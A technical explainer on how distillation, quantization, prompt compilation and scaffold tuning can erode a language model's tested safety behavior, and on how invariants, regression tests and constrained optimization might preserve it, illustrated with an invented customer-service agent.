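# Keeping safety behavior intact when automated steps optimize an AI system

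## What an automated pipeline does to a model after its safety tests

Companies that release a language model usually test its safety first by sending it harmful requests and counting how often it complies. After the tests, automated software often changes the system to make it cheaper, faster or better at some job. An *optimization step* is one such change, chosen because it improves a metric, usually cost or task performance. A system can improve on both while losing some of the safety behavior that the tests measured.

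### The parts of a deployed model

A language model computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. It produces a reply by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The results depend on the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training.

Users seldom interact with a model's weights alone. The operator puts a *system prompt* before the conversation, which gives standing instructions about the model's role and what it should decline. Users normally don't see this prompt. The *scaffold*, sometimes called a harness, is ordinary code that runs around the model and its system prompt. It builds prompts, calls tools such as an order database, routes requests and combines answers.

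The code around a model, called a scaffold, can be simple or elaborate. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) starts with the simplest case, in which a model $p_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ takes a prompt $x$ and produces an output $y$. In best-of-n sampling, the code collects $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper's own system adds a controller that picks the next reasoning move from a fixed menu, a generator that writes it, and an evaluator that scores the results and keeps the top few. Such code can affect safety even when the model stays the same. If 1% of a model's replies break a rule, the chance of at least one bad reply among eight independent samples is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 7.7%. Whether the user sees that reply depends on how it scores.

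The *artifact* is the exact system that results from these steps, made up of weights at a stated precision, a prompt, code and settings. The weights alone do not identify it. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that share an underlying model but have different safeguards.

The system prompt also affects safety. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on the preceding version, Fable 5.1, testers sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of its replies did not facilitate the harm. On the company's consumer site, with a near-final version of the production prompt, the figure was 99.53%, so the share of harmful replies fell roughly elevenfold with the same weights. Anthropic grades conservatively, and many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use but contained procedural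 detail. A tool that rewrites system prompts to improve some other score is therefore editing text that much of the safety result may depend on.

### Where refusals come from

Pretraining, a model's first round of training, teaches it to continue all kinds of text, including harmful text. Refusals come mostly from a second round, post-training. Developers show the model example conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests, then have people or other models score its replies, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI says new training techniques are the reason its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber *jailbreak* tests (a jailbreak is a prompt built to defeat refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

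A refusal is a learned tendency stored in the same weights as grammar and arithmetic, so an engineer cannot isolate it while changing everything else. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists rounding error, random noise in the weights and hardware faults among the changes that may be enough to degrade safety behavior, even without an attacker. Partly for this reason, developers add other layers of defense. OpenAI combines trained refusals with separate classifiers and offline detection of misuse, so changing the weights does not necessarily remove every defense.

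### How testers score safety

Testers send a system a fixed set of requests and label each reply. On harmful requests, the *refusal rate* is the share the system declines, and the *attack success rate* is the share for which it produces the harmful result. The two may not add up to 100%, because the system can also misunderstand a request or change the subject. Testers also measure *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, because a system that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate. XSTest, one of the benchmarks in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), detects over-refusal by pairing safe and unsafe prompts of matching structure. If an operator has its own rules, testers can measure the *violation rate*, the share of cases in which the system breaks a stated rule.

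Somebody has to label the replies, and whoever or whatever does so is the *judge*. The cheapest judge is a list of keywords. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) computes

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{responses containing refusal keywords}}{\text{queries in the benchmark}}.$$

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of nine terms, including "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous", so a complete guide to burglary counts as a refusal if it mentions that burglary is illegal. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, scored refusals both with keyword patterns and with a language model as judge, and the two rates differed by 65 percentage points for one compressed model.

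Most evaluators now use a language model as the judge, which handles partial refusals and disclaimers better but introduces scoring choices that aren't visible in the headline number. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) computes its unsafe-response rate over only the replies with a settled label, as $N_{\text{unsafe}}/(N_{\text{safe}}+N_{\text{unsafe}})$, but its refusal rate over all replies, so two rates from the same test run can cover different sets of replies.

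The accuracy of these judges depends heavily on the replies they grade. For refusals of harmless prompts, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors* checked 250 replies by hand and found two disagreements, both about whether a refusal was partial or full. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, reports 90.8% agreement on 500 replies. Nearly all the errors were safe replies that the judge marked unsafe; it marked 226 replies unsafe, while human annotators marked 186. Replies to jailbreak attacks are much harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on such replies and found the judges, on average, only slightly better than chance. That result needs some care because the human labelers saw only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge.

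*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying a reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. In the *SARSteer* sample precision was 183/226, or 81%, so a reported rate of 40% would shrink to about 32%. (The correction removes false alarms and does nothing about harmful replies that the judge missed.)

A steady bias in the judge does less damage to a comparison of a model before and after a change, since it affects both measurements. A bias that varies with the model's style is worse. Kadadekar found that compressed models that refused less also opened their refusals in more varied ways and wrote longer refusal-like text. An optimization step can therefore change the wording that a judge responds to, so part of a measured change in safety may be a change in judging error.

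### Four kinds of optimization step

*Distillation* trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The product is a new set of weights that costs less to run. Developers distill their own models, and third parties distill models that others have made. The objective usually rewards closeness to the teacher or good prediction of the next token. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) includes two alternative objectives that make the issue plain, with $W$ standing for the numbers under training (there, a short learned prefix). One is

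$$\min_W \; -\log q(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, W),$$

a penalty for giving low probability to the token that really comes next. The other is

$$\max_W \; \mathbb{E}_{q(y \mid x, W)} \, p(s=1 \mid x, y),$$

where $p(s=1 \mid x,y)$ is the probability, according to a separate guard model, that reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is safe. The first formula has no safety term at all.

*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits. In the most common form, which *Jagged Robustness* (2026) calls post-training quantization, software converts a finished model's weights from, say, 16-bit numbers to 8-bit integers without further training. It rounds the weights in a way meant to keep the model's outputs close to the original. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Developers, hosting companies and hobbyists who share converted files all quantize models, and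 *Q-realign* (2026) calls the step almost inevitable in modern deployment.

*Prompt compilation* searches for a better system prompt without changing the model's weights. A program proposes wordings and worked examples, tests each candidate prompt on a set of tasks, and keeps the one that scores highest. The user is typically a *deployer*, a company that builds a product on someone else's model and may not have access to its weights.

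*Scaffold tuning* applies similar trial and error to the code around the model. It may change how many replies the system samples, which requests go to a cheaper model, or whether a second model reviews an answer before the user sees it. The score is usually based on task success, sometimes with a deduction for cost or delay. Deployers do most of this work, sometimes by having an AI agent edit the code and rerun the tests.

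The steps also differ in whether the optimizer has a gradient, which is a calculation of how slightly changing each number would affect the score. Engineers can add a safety term directly to training when there is a gradient, but otherwise they can only try candidates and measure them.

| Step | What changes | Usual metric | Gradients available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | All the weights, in a new and smaller model | Closeness to the teacher; next-token prediction | Yes |
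| Quantization | The precision of the weights | Closeness to the original's outputs; memory; speed | Partly: the weights are open, but rounding has no useful gradient |
| Prompt compilation | System prompt and worked examples | Task score | Usually not |
| Scaffold tuning | Code, tool calls, routing, settings | Task success, cost, delay | No |

### What the metric leaves free to move

An optimizer ranks candidates by their score. If two candidates tie on the score and differ in what they refuse, the optimizer has no reason to prefer the safer one. Li and colleagues put this in a line:

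$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(f_{\hat\theta}) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \Delta S \approx 0.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the original model, $f_{\hat\theta}$ the optimized one, $\mathcal{L}$ the error on the task, and $\Delta S = |S(f_\theta) - S(f_{\hat\theta})|$ the change in some security property $S$, such as resistance to jailbreaks. This change is called *security drift*, and security can improve or worsen. Quantizing a Llama model with 8 billion weights to 4 bits changed the outcome for six of 100 harmful prompts, only two of them from refusal to compliance. The direction of the change is what matters for approval, but the absolute value in the definition discards it.

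A model's safety can get worse while its quality scores stay good. Across 51 combinations of model and precision, Kadadekar found nine in which text quality held steady or rose while refusals dropped by roughly 12 to 68 points. None of the models was larger than the 7-billion-weight class, so the size of the losses may not carry over to frontier systems, but even there, good text quality would not be evidence that refusals were intact.

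Sometimes optimizing the metric makes the system less safe. If a prompt compiler maximizes the share of conversations that end with the customer's request fulfilled, every correct refusal counts as a failure, and a prompt with a weaker safety rule scores higher. Li and colleagues add that operators often run security tests on the original model, so they often ship a different build from the one that passed.

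Engineers can respond by adding a *constraint* that steers the optimizer away from candidates whose safety measurements fall outside a set limit. They can leave the optimizer unchanged and run a *regression suite*, a fixed set of tests, on each candidate, rejecting any that has lost behavior the earlier version had. Or they can treat the finished model as a changed system that needs *re-certification*, a new decision on whether the evidence still supports its approval.

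### An invented customer-service agent

In this invented example, a furniture retailer uses an agent built on a large model to answer customers, look up orders and issue refunds. The agent must not show one customer's data to another, refund more than $200 without a human's approval, or help with fraud. A reviewer runs 2,000 test conversations and finds a violation in ten of them. This 0.5% violation rate is below the 1% limit, so the reviewer approves the agent. The approved version becomes the *reference model*, which any later version is compared against.

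To cut costs, the retailer's supplier then distills the model into one a tenth the size, which matches the original on ordinary questions about orders. A hosting company quantizes the smaller model to 4 bits after checking that its next-token predictions barely change. The retailer's engineers run a prompt compiler to raise the share of conversations that close without a human, and the prompt it selects has a shorter paragraph on refunds. Finally, a scaffold tuner saves 400 milliseconds per conversation by removing a second model call that checked refunds before they went out.

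Each team's own metric has improved. But the weights, precision, prompt and code all differ from what the reviewer tested, and the only violation rate on file is the 0.5% from that test.

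## What it means for a safety property to survive a change

The retailer wants its 0.5% result to carry over to the new agent. Software engineers have long worked on a similar problem, because compilers also rewrite programs that somebody has already checked.

### Invariants and safety properties

An *invariant* is a condition that is true when a program starts and stays true after every step. In a program that moves money between two accounts, the sum of the balances should be an invariant. To prove that a condition is invariant, an engineer checks that it holds in the starting state, then shows that if it holds before any kind of step, it still holds afterward. By induction it always holds, so nobody has to examine whole runs. Manolios and Trefler describe this as the usual way to prove a safety property.

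*Safety property* has a technical meaning here, which goes back to a 1977 paper by Leslie Lamport: something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put it formally. Let a run $\sigma$ be an infinite sequence of states, $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states, and $P$ the set of allowed runs. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

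A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation $\beta$ can undo the violation. "No refund above $200 goes out before a human approves it" is a safety property because the violation happens when the refund is paid. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens. A run in which a customer is still waiting can still satisfy it, because the answer might come later.

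A system needs both kinds. As the newsletter Computer Things notes, a system that just sits there satisfies every safety property.

In an optimization pipeline, the steps are changes to the system itself. Write $A$ for the artifact before a change and $A'$ for the artifact after it. A *safety invariant* is a stated property $I$ for which

$$I(A) \;\Rightarrow\; I(A').$$

If a reviewer establishes $I$ for the first artifact and every later step preserves it, then $I$ holds for the last artifact by the same induction.

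### What a verified compiler proves

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, and usually rearranges it to run faster. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, presents CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language that comes with a machine-checked proof. For a source program $S$, its compiled version $C$ and any requirement $\mathit{Spec}$ on observable behavior, the proof gives

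$$S \models \mathit{Spec} \;\Rightarrow\; C \models \mathit{Spec},$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". It covers all such requirements at once because Leroy proves something stronger: if the source program cannot crash, everything the compiled program does is something the source program could have done. CompCert works in 14 passes. Each has its own guarantee, and the guarantees combine into one for the whole chain.

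Leroy also describes a less laborious approach, in which engineers can leave the compiler unproved and run a *validator* on each output. The validator compares the output with the source and rejects the output unless it can establish that the two match. This resembles running a test suite on every candidate, except that a validator reasons about all inputs instead of a sample.

A guarantee that a change preserves behavior covers only what the definition of behavior includes. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) describes a function that reads a secret key, uses it, and then overwrites it with zero so that an attacker can't find it in memory later. The program never reads the variable again, so the compiler deletes the overwrite as useless. The optimized program returns the same results as before, but the key may stay in memory.

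This compiler has no bug. Researchers have proved the optimization, *dead store elimination*, correct by several methods, and the widely used compiler GCC applies it by default when optimization is on. D'Silva and colleagues trace the problem to the proofs' model of a computer, which includes the program's variables but not what remains in memory after a function returns. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) surveys the workarounds programmers have devised to stop compilers from removing their wiping code.

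Catching such a loss afterwards can be harder than checking correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a removal of dead stores is correct, but that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the removal has introduced a new leak.

The refund check that the retailer's scaffold tuner removed is much like the overwritten key. If no tuning conversation contained a bad refund, removing the check did not change any score.

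### Properties that no single run can break

Even a proof that the new system does only what the old one could have done can be too weak to show that a safety property survived. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) consider a system that can output any of 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, because 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is. A replacement that always outputs the secret bit produces only outputs that were possible before, but anyone who sees them learns the secret.

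Clarkson and Schneider call such a policy a *hyperproperty*, a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs. Removing runs can break a hyperproperty, though it never breaks a property of single runs.

A change can raise a system's violation rate without making any new outputs possible. Suppose an agent refuses a certain fraud request 99 times in 100 and gives instructions the other time. An engineer then adds a cache that stores one reply and serves it to everyone who sends that request. If the cache happens to store the instructions, the violation rate on that request goes from 1% to 100%.

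Claims about rates are also hard to refute. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of mean response time over all runs. After any finite number of slow responses, enough fast ones could still bring the mean down. Testers have the same problem with a model that samples its replies, so they estimate a rate with some margin of error.

### Six candidate forms

A language model has no source program whose meaning its weights must match, so somebody has to choose what a change must preserve.

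The form closest to ordinary software is a *structural rule*, which code can check on each run:

$$\forall \tau \in T(A'):\; \varphi(\tau) = 1.$$

Here $T(A')$ is the set of runs of the new artifact, and $\varphi$ is a program that returns 1 if a run $\tau$ obeys the rule. If the rule is the $200 refund limit and the payment system enforces it outside the model, no change to the weights or the prompt can break it, but a scaffold tuner with access to the payment system's code still can. A rule about the text of replies is harder to guarantee, because the model produces the text. *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for models with open weights, accepts any deterministic check on the complete response. It resolves every response whose probability is above a stated tolerance.

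Many rules start out as sentences in a policy document, and translating them into a formal language is error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that automatic translations into one formal planning language had correct syntax 96.1% of the time but the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. If a rule is mistranslated, even a sound checker gives false assurance.

The retailer's 1% limit is an *absolute violation rate*:

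$$V(A') = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[A' \text{ breaks the rule on } x\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the distribution of requests. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form with the attack success rate as the measured quantity. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) offers formal bounds on the probability of harmful output, but relative to a "safety oracle", which is to say a judge, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the bound.

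A limit of this form doesn't depend on how the earlier version behaved. The retailer's agent could go from 10 violations to 20 without exceeding it, even if the old 10 were all refunds slightly over the allowed amount and the new 20 all exposed customers' addresses.

Engineers can instead limit the *average loss relative to the reference model*. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, start from a set of $n$ prompts $x_i$, each with a desired safe reply $y_i$. The loss on a prompt is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the safe reply. With $\pi_0$ for the reference model and $\pi$ for the changed one, the rise in loss and the limit on its average are

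$$\Delta\ell_i = \log \pi_0(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta\ell_i \le \varepsilon_{\text{avg}}.$$

Suppose a test uses 200 prompts and allows the negative log-probability of the safe reply to rise by 0.1 on average. The rises can then add up to 20, so four prompts could rise by 5 each if the other 196 didn't change. A rise of 5 divides the probability of the safe reply by $e^5$, or about 148. The probability of a short refusal would fall from 0.9 to about 0.006.

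Small improvements on most prompts allow more damage on the others. If all but seven prompts improve by 0.1, those seven can rise by 5 and the average still passes. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that, in general, under an average limit $\mu$, a share $\alpha$ of the cases can worsen by more than $\tau$ whenever $\alpha\tau < \mu$. An average limit still gives some protection. In this example, if no prompt improves, at most 2% can rise by 5 or more, but close to half can rise by 0.2.

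Entesari and Fazlyab prefer a limit on the *share of cases that worsen*, known as a *chance constraint*:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i > \tau\} \le \alpha.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The main experiments use $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. With 200 prompts, these settings let ten prompts worsen by any amount, so the four bad prompts from the example, at 2%, pass this test too. But the test rejects a model on which 11 prompts rise by 0.11 each, a mean rise of about 0.006. The share limit controls how many prompts worsen by more than $\tau$, but not how far beyond $\tau$ they rise. An engineer who cares about both needs a second limit on the largest rise, or a smaller $\alpha$ for the most serious prompts.

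Both forms measure the probability of one particular safe reply, so a model that now refuses in different words can show a large rise in loss without becoming less safe.

The strictest candidate works on labels and allows *no negative flips*. A negative flip is a test case that passed before the change and fails after it. With $c(x_i) = 1$ for a pass and 0 for a failure, the condition is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{c_{\text{old}}(x_i) = 1 \text{ and } c_{\text{new}}(x_i) = 0\} = 0.$$

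The measure comes from image classification. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan and colleagues divided the number of flips by the total number of cases. Xie and colleagues applied the measure to language in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), they wrote the update as a constrained problem, in which the flip rate had to be zero or at most a given constant, and then relaxed the problem for training.

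Ordinary updates break a substantial number of tasks that the old version could do. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new releases within several families of open models. On one programming benchmark, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

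An overall score can rise even as cases that used to pass start to fail. Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, asked a model to write formal checks for 295 behaviors of hardware designs, then renamed the identifiers in the designs without changing their meaning. Accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.7%, but of the 159 behaviors the model had got right, 31 now came out wrong, while 60 others became right. *Churn*, the share of cases whose label changes in either direction, was therefore about 31%. The negative flip rate is 10.5% of all cases by Yan and colleagues' formula, or 19.5% of the cases that passed before by Sheng and Lu's, so anyone setting a limit on flips has to specify the denominator.

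Requiring zero flips is too strict for a model that samples its replies. Suppose a model refuses each of 200 harmful prompts with probability 0.99 and happens to refuse them all in the first test. If nothing changes, it will refuse them all in a second test only about 13% of the time. Making the model always pick its most likely token removes this problem, but then the test covers a setting that customers may never use. Rounding alone can also cause flips, as it did in the 4-bit Llama model that Li and colleagues tested. Requiring zero flips makes most sense for a short list of severe cases, each run many times and scored on whether its refusal rate stays acceptable.

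The remaining candidate, *feature stability*, looks inside the model. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, split a model's internal activity into many features and identified a "safety circuit", less than 2% of them, that contributes to refusals. Written as a limit, their condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_{k \in \mathcal{S}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_k(x;\theta_0)\,\|\,f_k(x;\theta)\big) \le \epsilon,$$

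where $\mathcal{S}$ is the circuit, $f_k$ the activity of feature $k$, $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ the old and new weights, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far the new activity has moved from the old. If the limit holds, and the features respond smoothly to changes in the weights, a theorem caps the change in average refusal probability at a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. That is a limit on an average again. The theorem also leaves open whether the chosen circuit really produces the refusals, which Liu and colleagues test by experiment.

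A feature can seem relevant to safety and still be useless for checking whether safety behavior survived a change. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers (probes) to tell harmful from harmless requests using a model's internal activity. They then applied the same probes, without retraining them, to 138 versions of eight chat models that had been further trained on harmless data. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, so a rule requiring this feature to stay stable would have approved that version.

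Readings taken just before the answer begins did track the models' behavior. In versions whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points, the probe kept a median 38% of its original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the others. Even with these readings, no single cutoff works for all models. One Gemma version kept refusing with 42% of the separation left, while a version of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusals retained 76%.

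*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) tracked the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had tied to refusing. In one small Llama model, quantization changed the reading of this direction about as much in a setting where behavior stayed the same as in one where behavior shifted. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several distinct refusal directions that share a component, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that a single direction captures refusal less cleanly in models that reason at length before answering. A student model produced by distillation also has its own features, which don't necessarily match the teacher's. Feature readings may help engineers find out why refusals weakened, but on this evidence they can't replace behavioral tests.

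### Systems that refuse everything

Leroy notes that a compiler that reports an error on every program counts as verified, "although useless", and leaves usefulness to ordinary testing. For a language model, engineers can include a limit on over-refusal in the invariant. Flip counts can cover over-refusal if the suite contains harmless requests that the reference model answered, because each new refusal of one is then a negative flip.

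| Form | A system that refuses everything | Four of 200 prompts rise in loss by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Structural rule on refunds | Passes | Passes unless a run breaks the rule |
| Violation rate of at most 1% | Passes | Passes if at most two replies are violations |
| Average rise of at most 0.1 | Can pass if all the prompts are harmful | Passes, exactly at the limit |
| At most 5% of cases rise by more than 0.1 | Can pass if all the prompts are harmful | Passes, at 2% |
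| No negative flips | Passes if all the prompts are harmful | Fails if any reply turns from safe to unsafe |
| Feature stability | Can pass if a filter outside the model does the refusing | Depends on whether the chosen features moved |

### The specification objection

All six forms need somebody to say in advance what counts as bad, whether by a rule, a label, a preferred reply or a choice of feature. One can argue that this makes the whole project impossible:

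1. An invariant needs a statement that settles, for any behavior of the system, whether that behavior is acceptable.
2. Whether a reply does harm often depends on facts outside the conversation, such as who is asking and what they will do with the answer.
3. So no statement about the system's behavior can settle every case.
4. An optimization step may change anything that the statement leaves out.
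5. Therefore safety behavior as a whole cannot be an invariant.

The second premise is hard to deny. Suppose someone gives the retailer's agent an order number and a surname and asks where the sofa is going. Answering is harmless if the caller is the customer but dangerous if he is the customer's violent ex-husband. The two conversations can match word for word, in which case any program $\varphi$ must give them the same label. Code can check a cruder rule, such as never reading out an address, but then the agent turns away honest customers, and the rule covers only the harm its author thought of. Alpern and Schneider likewise thought it naive to hope for a proof that their formal definition of safety was correct, because "bad things" is not a well-defined concept.

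*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that once software connects a language model to a computing device, nobody can decide, certify or enforce its safety after the fact, and that safety is not compositional. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a related theorem. Such results rule out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible system, but engineers don't need one that general. Leroy's validators also face an undecidable problem, and they reject whatever they cannot establish. Deng and Namjoshi likewise follow their hardness result with a fast, approximate algorithm that removes dead stores securely. Some safe candidates fail under this approach.

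The specification argument is weakest in its first premise. Read strictly, it would mean that no compiler preserves anything worth having, since no specification covers everything a program's users care about. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses partial guarantees instead. Its compiler for a small Rust-like language rules out one class of memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it. It doesn't rule out division by zero, and the definition of *partial safety* specifies which errors may remain. Engineers then deal with those by other means, and verified compilation preserves the combined result down to machine-level code.

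A partial invariant for a language model can be useful in the same way, as long as the statement includes its scope. The argument's conclusion still holds for safety as a whole, and the fourth premise still applies. Compiler passes mostly aren't driven toward gaps in a specification, but an optimizer that maximizes a score may well find them. For example, if a rule limits cash refunds, a prompt compiler rewarded for closed conversations may select a prompt that leads the model to give out store credit.

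A defensible statement for the retailer would specify the 2,000 conversations, the 4-bit weights, the prompt, the tools and the judge. It might require that at most 1% of conversations break a listed rule, that harmless requests still get answered as often as before, and that no test of customer privacy goes from pass to fail. If all the conversations are in English and none mentions store credit, the statement doesn't cover Spanish-speaking customers or store credit.

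## Safety as a constraint on the optimizer

The retailer could give a statement like this to the optimizer itself. In *constrained optimization*, a program looks for the best score among the candidates that stay within stated limits:

$$\max_\theta \; R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\theta) \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

$\theta$ is whatever the optimizer may change, $R$ is the reward, and each $C_i$ is a measured quantity with an upper limit $d_i$. For the retailer, $R$ could be the share of conversations that close without a human. $C_1$ could be the violation rate, with a limit of 1%, and $C_2$ the share of harmless requests that the agent declines. A candidate that meets every limit is *feasible*. A candidate with a violation rate of 1.1% is infeasible, however many conversations it closes.

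### Penalties, Pareto fronts and limits

A *penalty* is the more common approach. The optimizer maximizes $R - wC$, where $w$ is a fixed weight. Suppose a prompt compiler has found three candidates, and the score subtracts $w$ points for each percentage point of violations:

| Prompt | Conversations closed | Violation rate | Score, $w=2$ | Score, $w=5$ | Score, $w=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.4% | 69.2 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
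| B | 76% | 0.9% | 74.2 | 71.5 | 62.5 |
| C | 85% | 3.0% | 79.0 | 70.0 | 40.0 |

B is the best prompt under the 1% limit, and the optimizer selects it at any weight between about 4.3 and 12. But the weight only sets how many additional closed conversations offset each violation. If a later version of C closes 90% of conversations, its score at $w=5$ rises to 75, and the optimizer picks it even though its violation rate is three times the limit.

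Sometimes no weight selects the best feasible prompt. If B closed only 72% of conversations, it would still be the best feasible prompt, but A would outscore it at any weight above 4, and C would outscore it at any weight below about 6.2.

Another option is to compute the *Pareto front*, the candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on both measures, and let a person choose. The front shows how much a stricter limit would worsen the result on the other measure. But a candidate can be on the front and still exceed the limit, as C does; all three prompts are on it. If the person first discards every candidate above 1%, they are applying a threshold.

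Experiments with penalties show the same difficulty. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to be safer by reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. Safety improved a lot but general abilities suffered when there was no penalty for moving away from the original model. Adding the standard penalty restored those abilities but removed much of the safety gain.

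### Finding the weight from the limit

There is a standard way to let the limit determine the weight. For a single cost, define the *Lagrangian*

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(C(\theta) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Suppose that for each $\theta$ an opponent picks the *multiplier* $\lambda$ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If $C(\theta)$ is above $d$, the bracket is positive, so raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit. If $C(\theta)$ is below $d$, raising $\lambda$ increases $L$, so the opponent picks zero and $L$ equals $R$. If $C(\theta)$ is exactly $d$, $\lambda$ has no effect and $L$ again equals $R$. Maximizing $L$ over $\theta$ against this opponent therefore solves the original constrained problem.

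A program can play both sides in turn. It improves $\theta$ for the current $\lambda$, by following $\nabla R - \lambda \nabla C$ if it has gradients. Then it moves $\lambda$ in the direction that lowers $L$. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(C-d)$, so with step size $\eta$ the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C(\theta) - d)\big).$$

The multiplier goes up while the system is over the limit and comes down when it is under.

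For example, let a setting $x$ control how readily the agent grants requests. The agent's violation rate is $x$ percent, its reward is $6x - x^2$, and the violation limit is 1%. For a given $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is largest at $x = (6-\lambda)/2$. We start with $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = 1$.

- Round 1: $x = 3$, so the violation rate is 3%, two points over. The multiplier becomes $0 + 2 = 2$.
- Round 2: $x = 2$, so the violation rate is 2%, one point over. The multiplier becomes $2 + 1 = 3$.

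Each further round halves the excess, and $\lambda$ approaches 4, where $x = 1$. At that point the method is the same as a penalty with weight 4, but the engineer didn't have to guess the weight. An engineer who stops after two rounds has an agent with twice the permitted violations. If there are several costs, each has its own multiplier.

The method also shares a weakness with penalties. In the version of the prompt example where B closes 72% of conversations, the multiplier stays around 5.8, where A and C tie, and the program switches between them and never selects B. When the list of candidates is short, it's simpler to measure them all, discard those over the limit and take the best of the rest.

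### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

Entesari and Fazlyab apply their limit on the share of worsened cases during *fine-tuning*, which trains a finished model further on examples of a new task. As before, $\Delta\ell_i$ is the rise in loss on safety prompt $i$ relative to the reference model. At most a share $\alpha$ of these rises may exceed $\tau$.

A count like this has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it the same. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace each prompt's 0 or 1 with a ramp:

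$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + \beta(\Delta\ell_i - \tau),\, 0\big) - \alpha \;\le\; 0.$$

The ramp is never lower than the 0 or 1 it replaces, so a model that meets this condition also meets the limit on the share.

The main experiments set $\beta = 10$. With the values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ already given (0.1 and 0.05), the ramp simplifies to $10\max(\Delta\ell_i, 0)$, and the condition becomes

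$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\Delta\ell_i, 0) \le 0.005.$$

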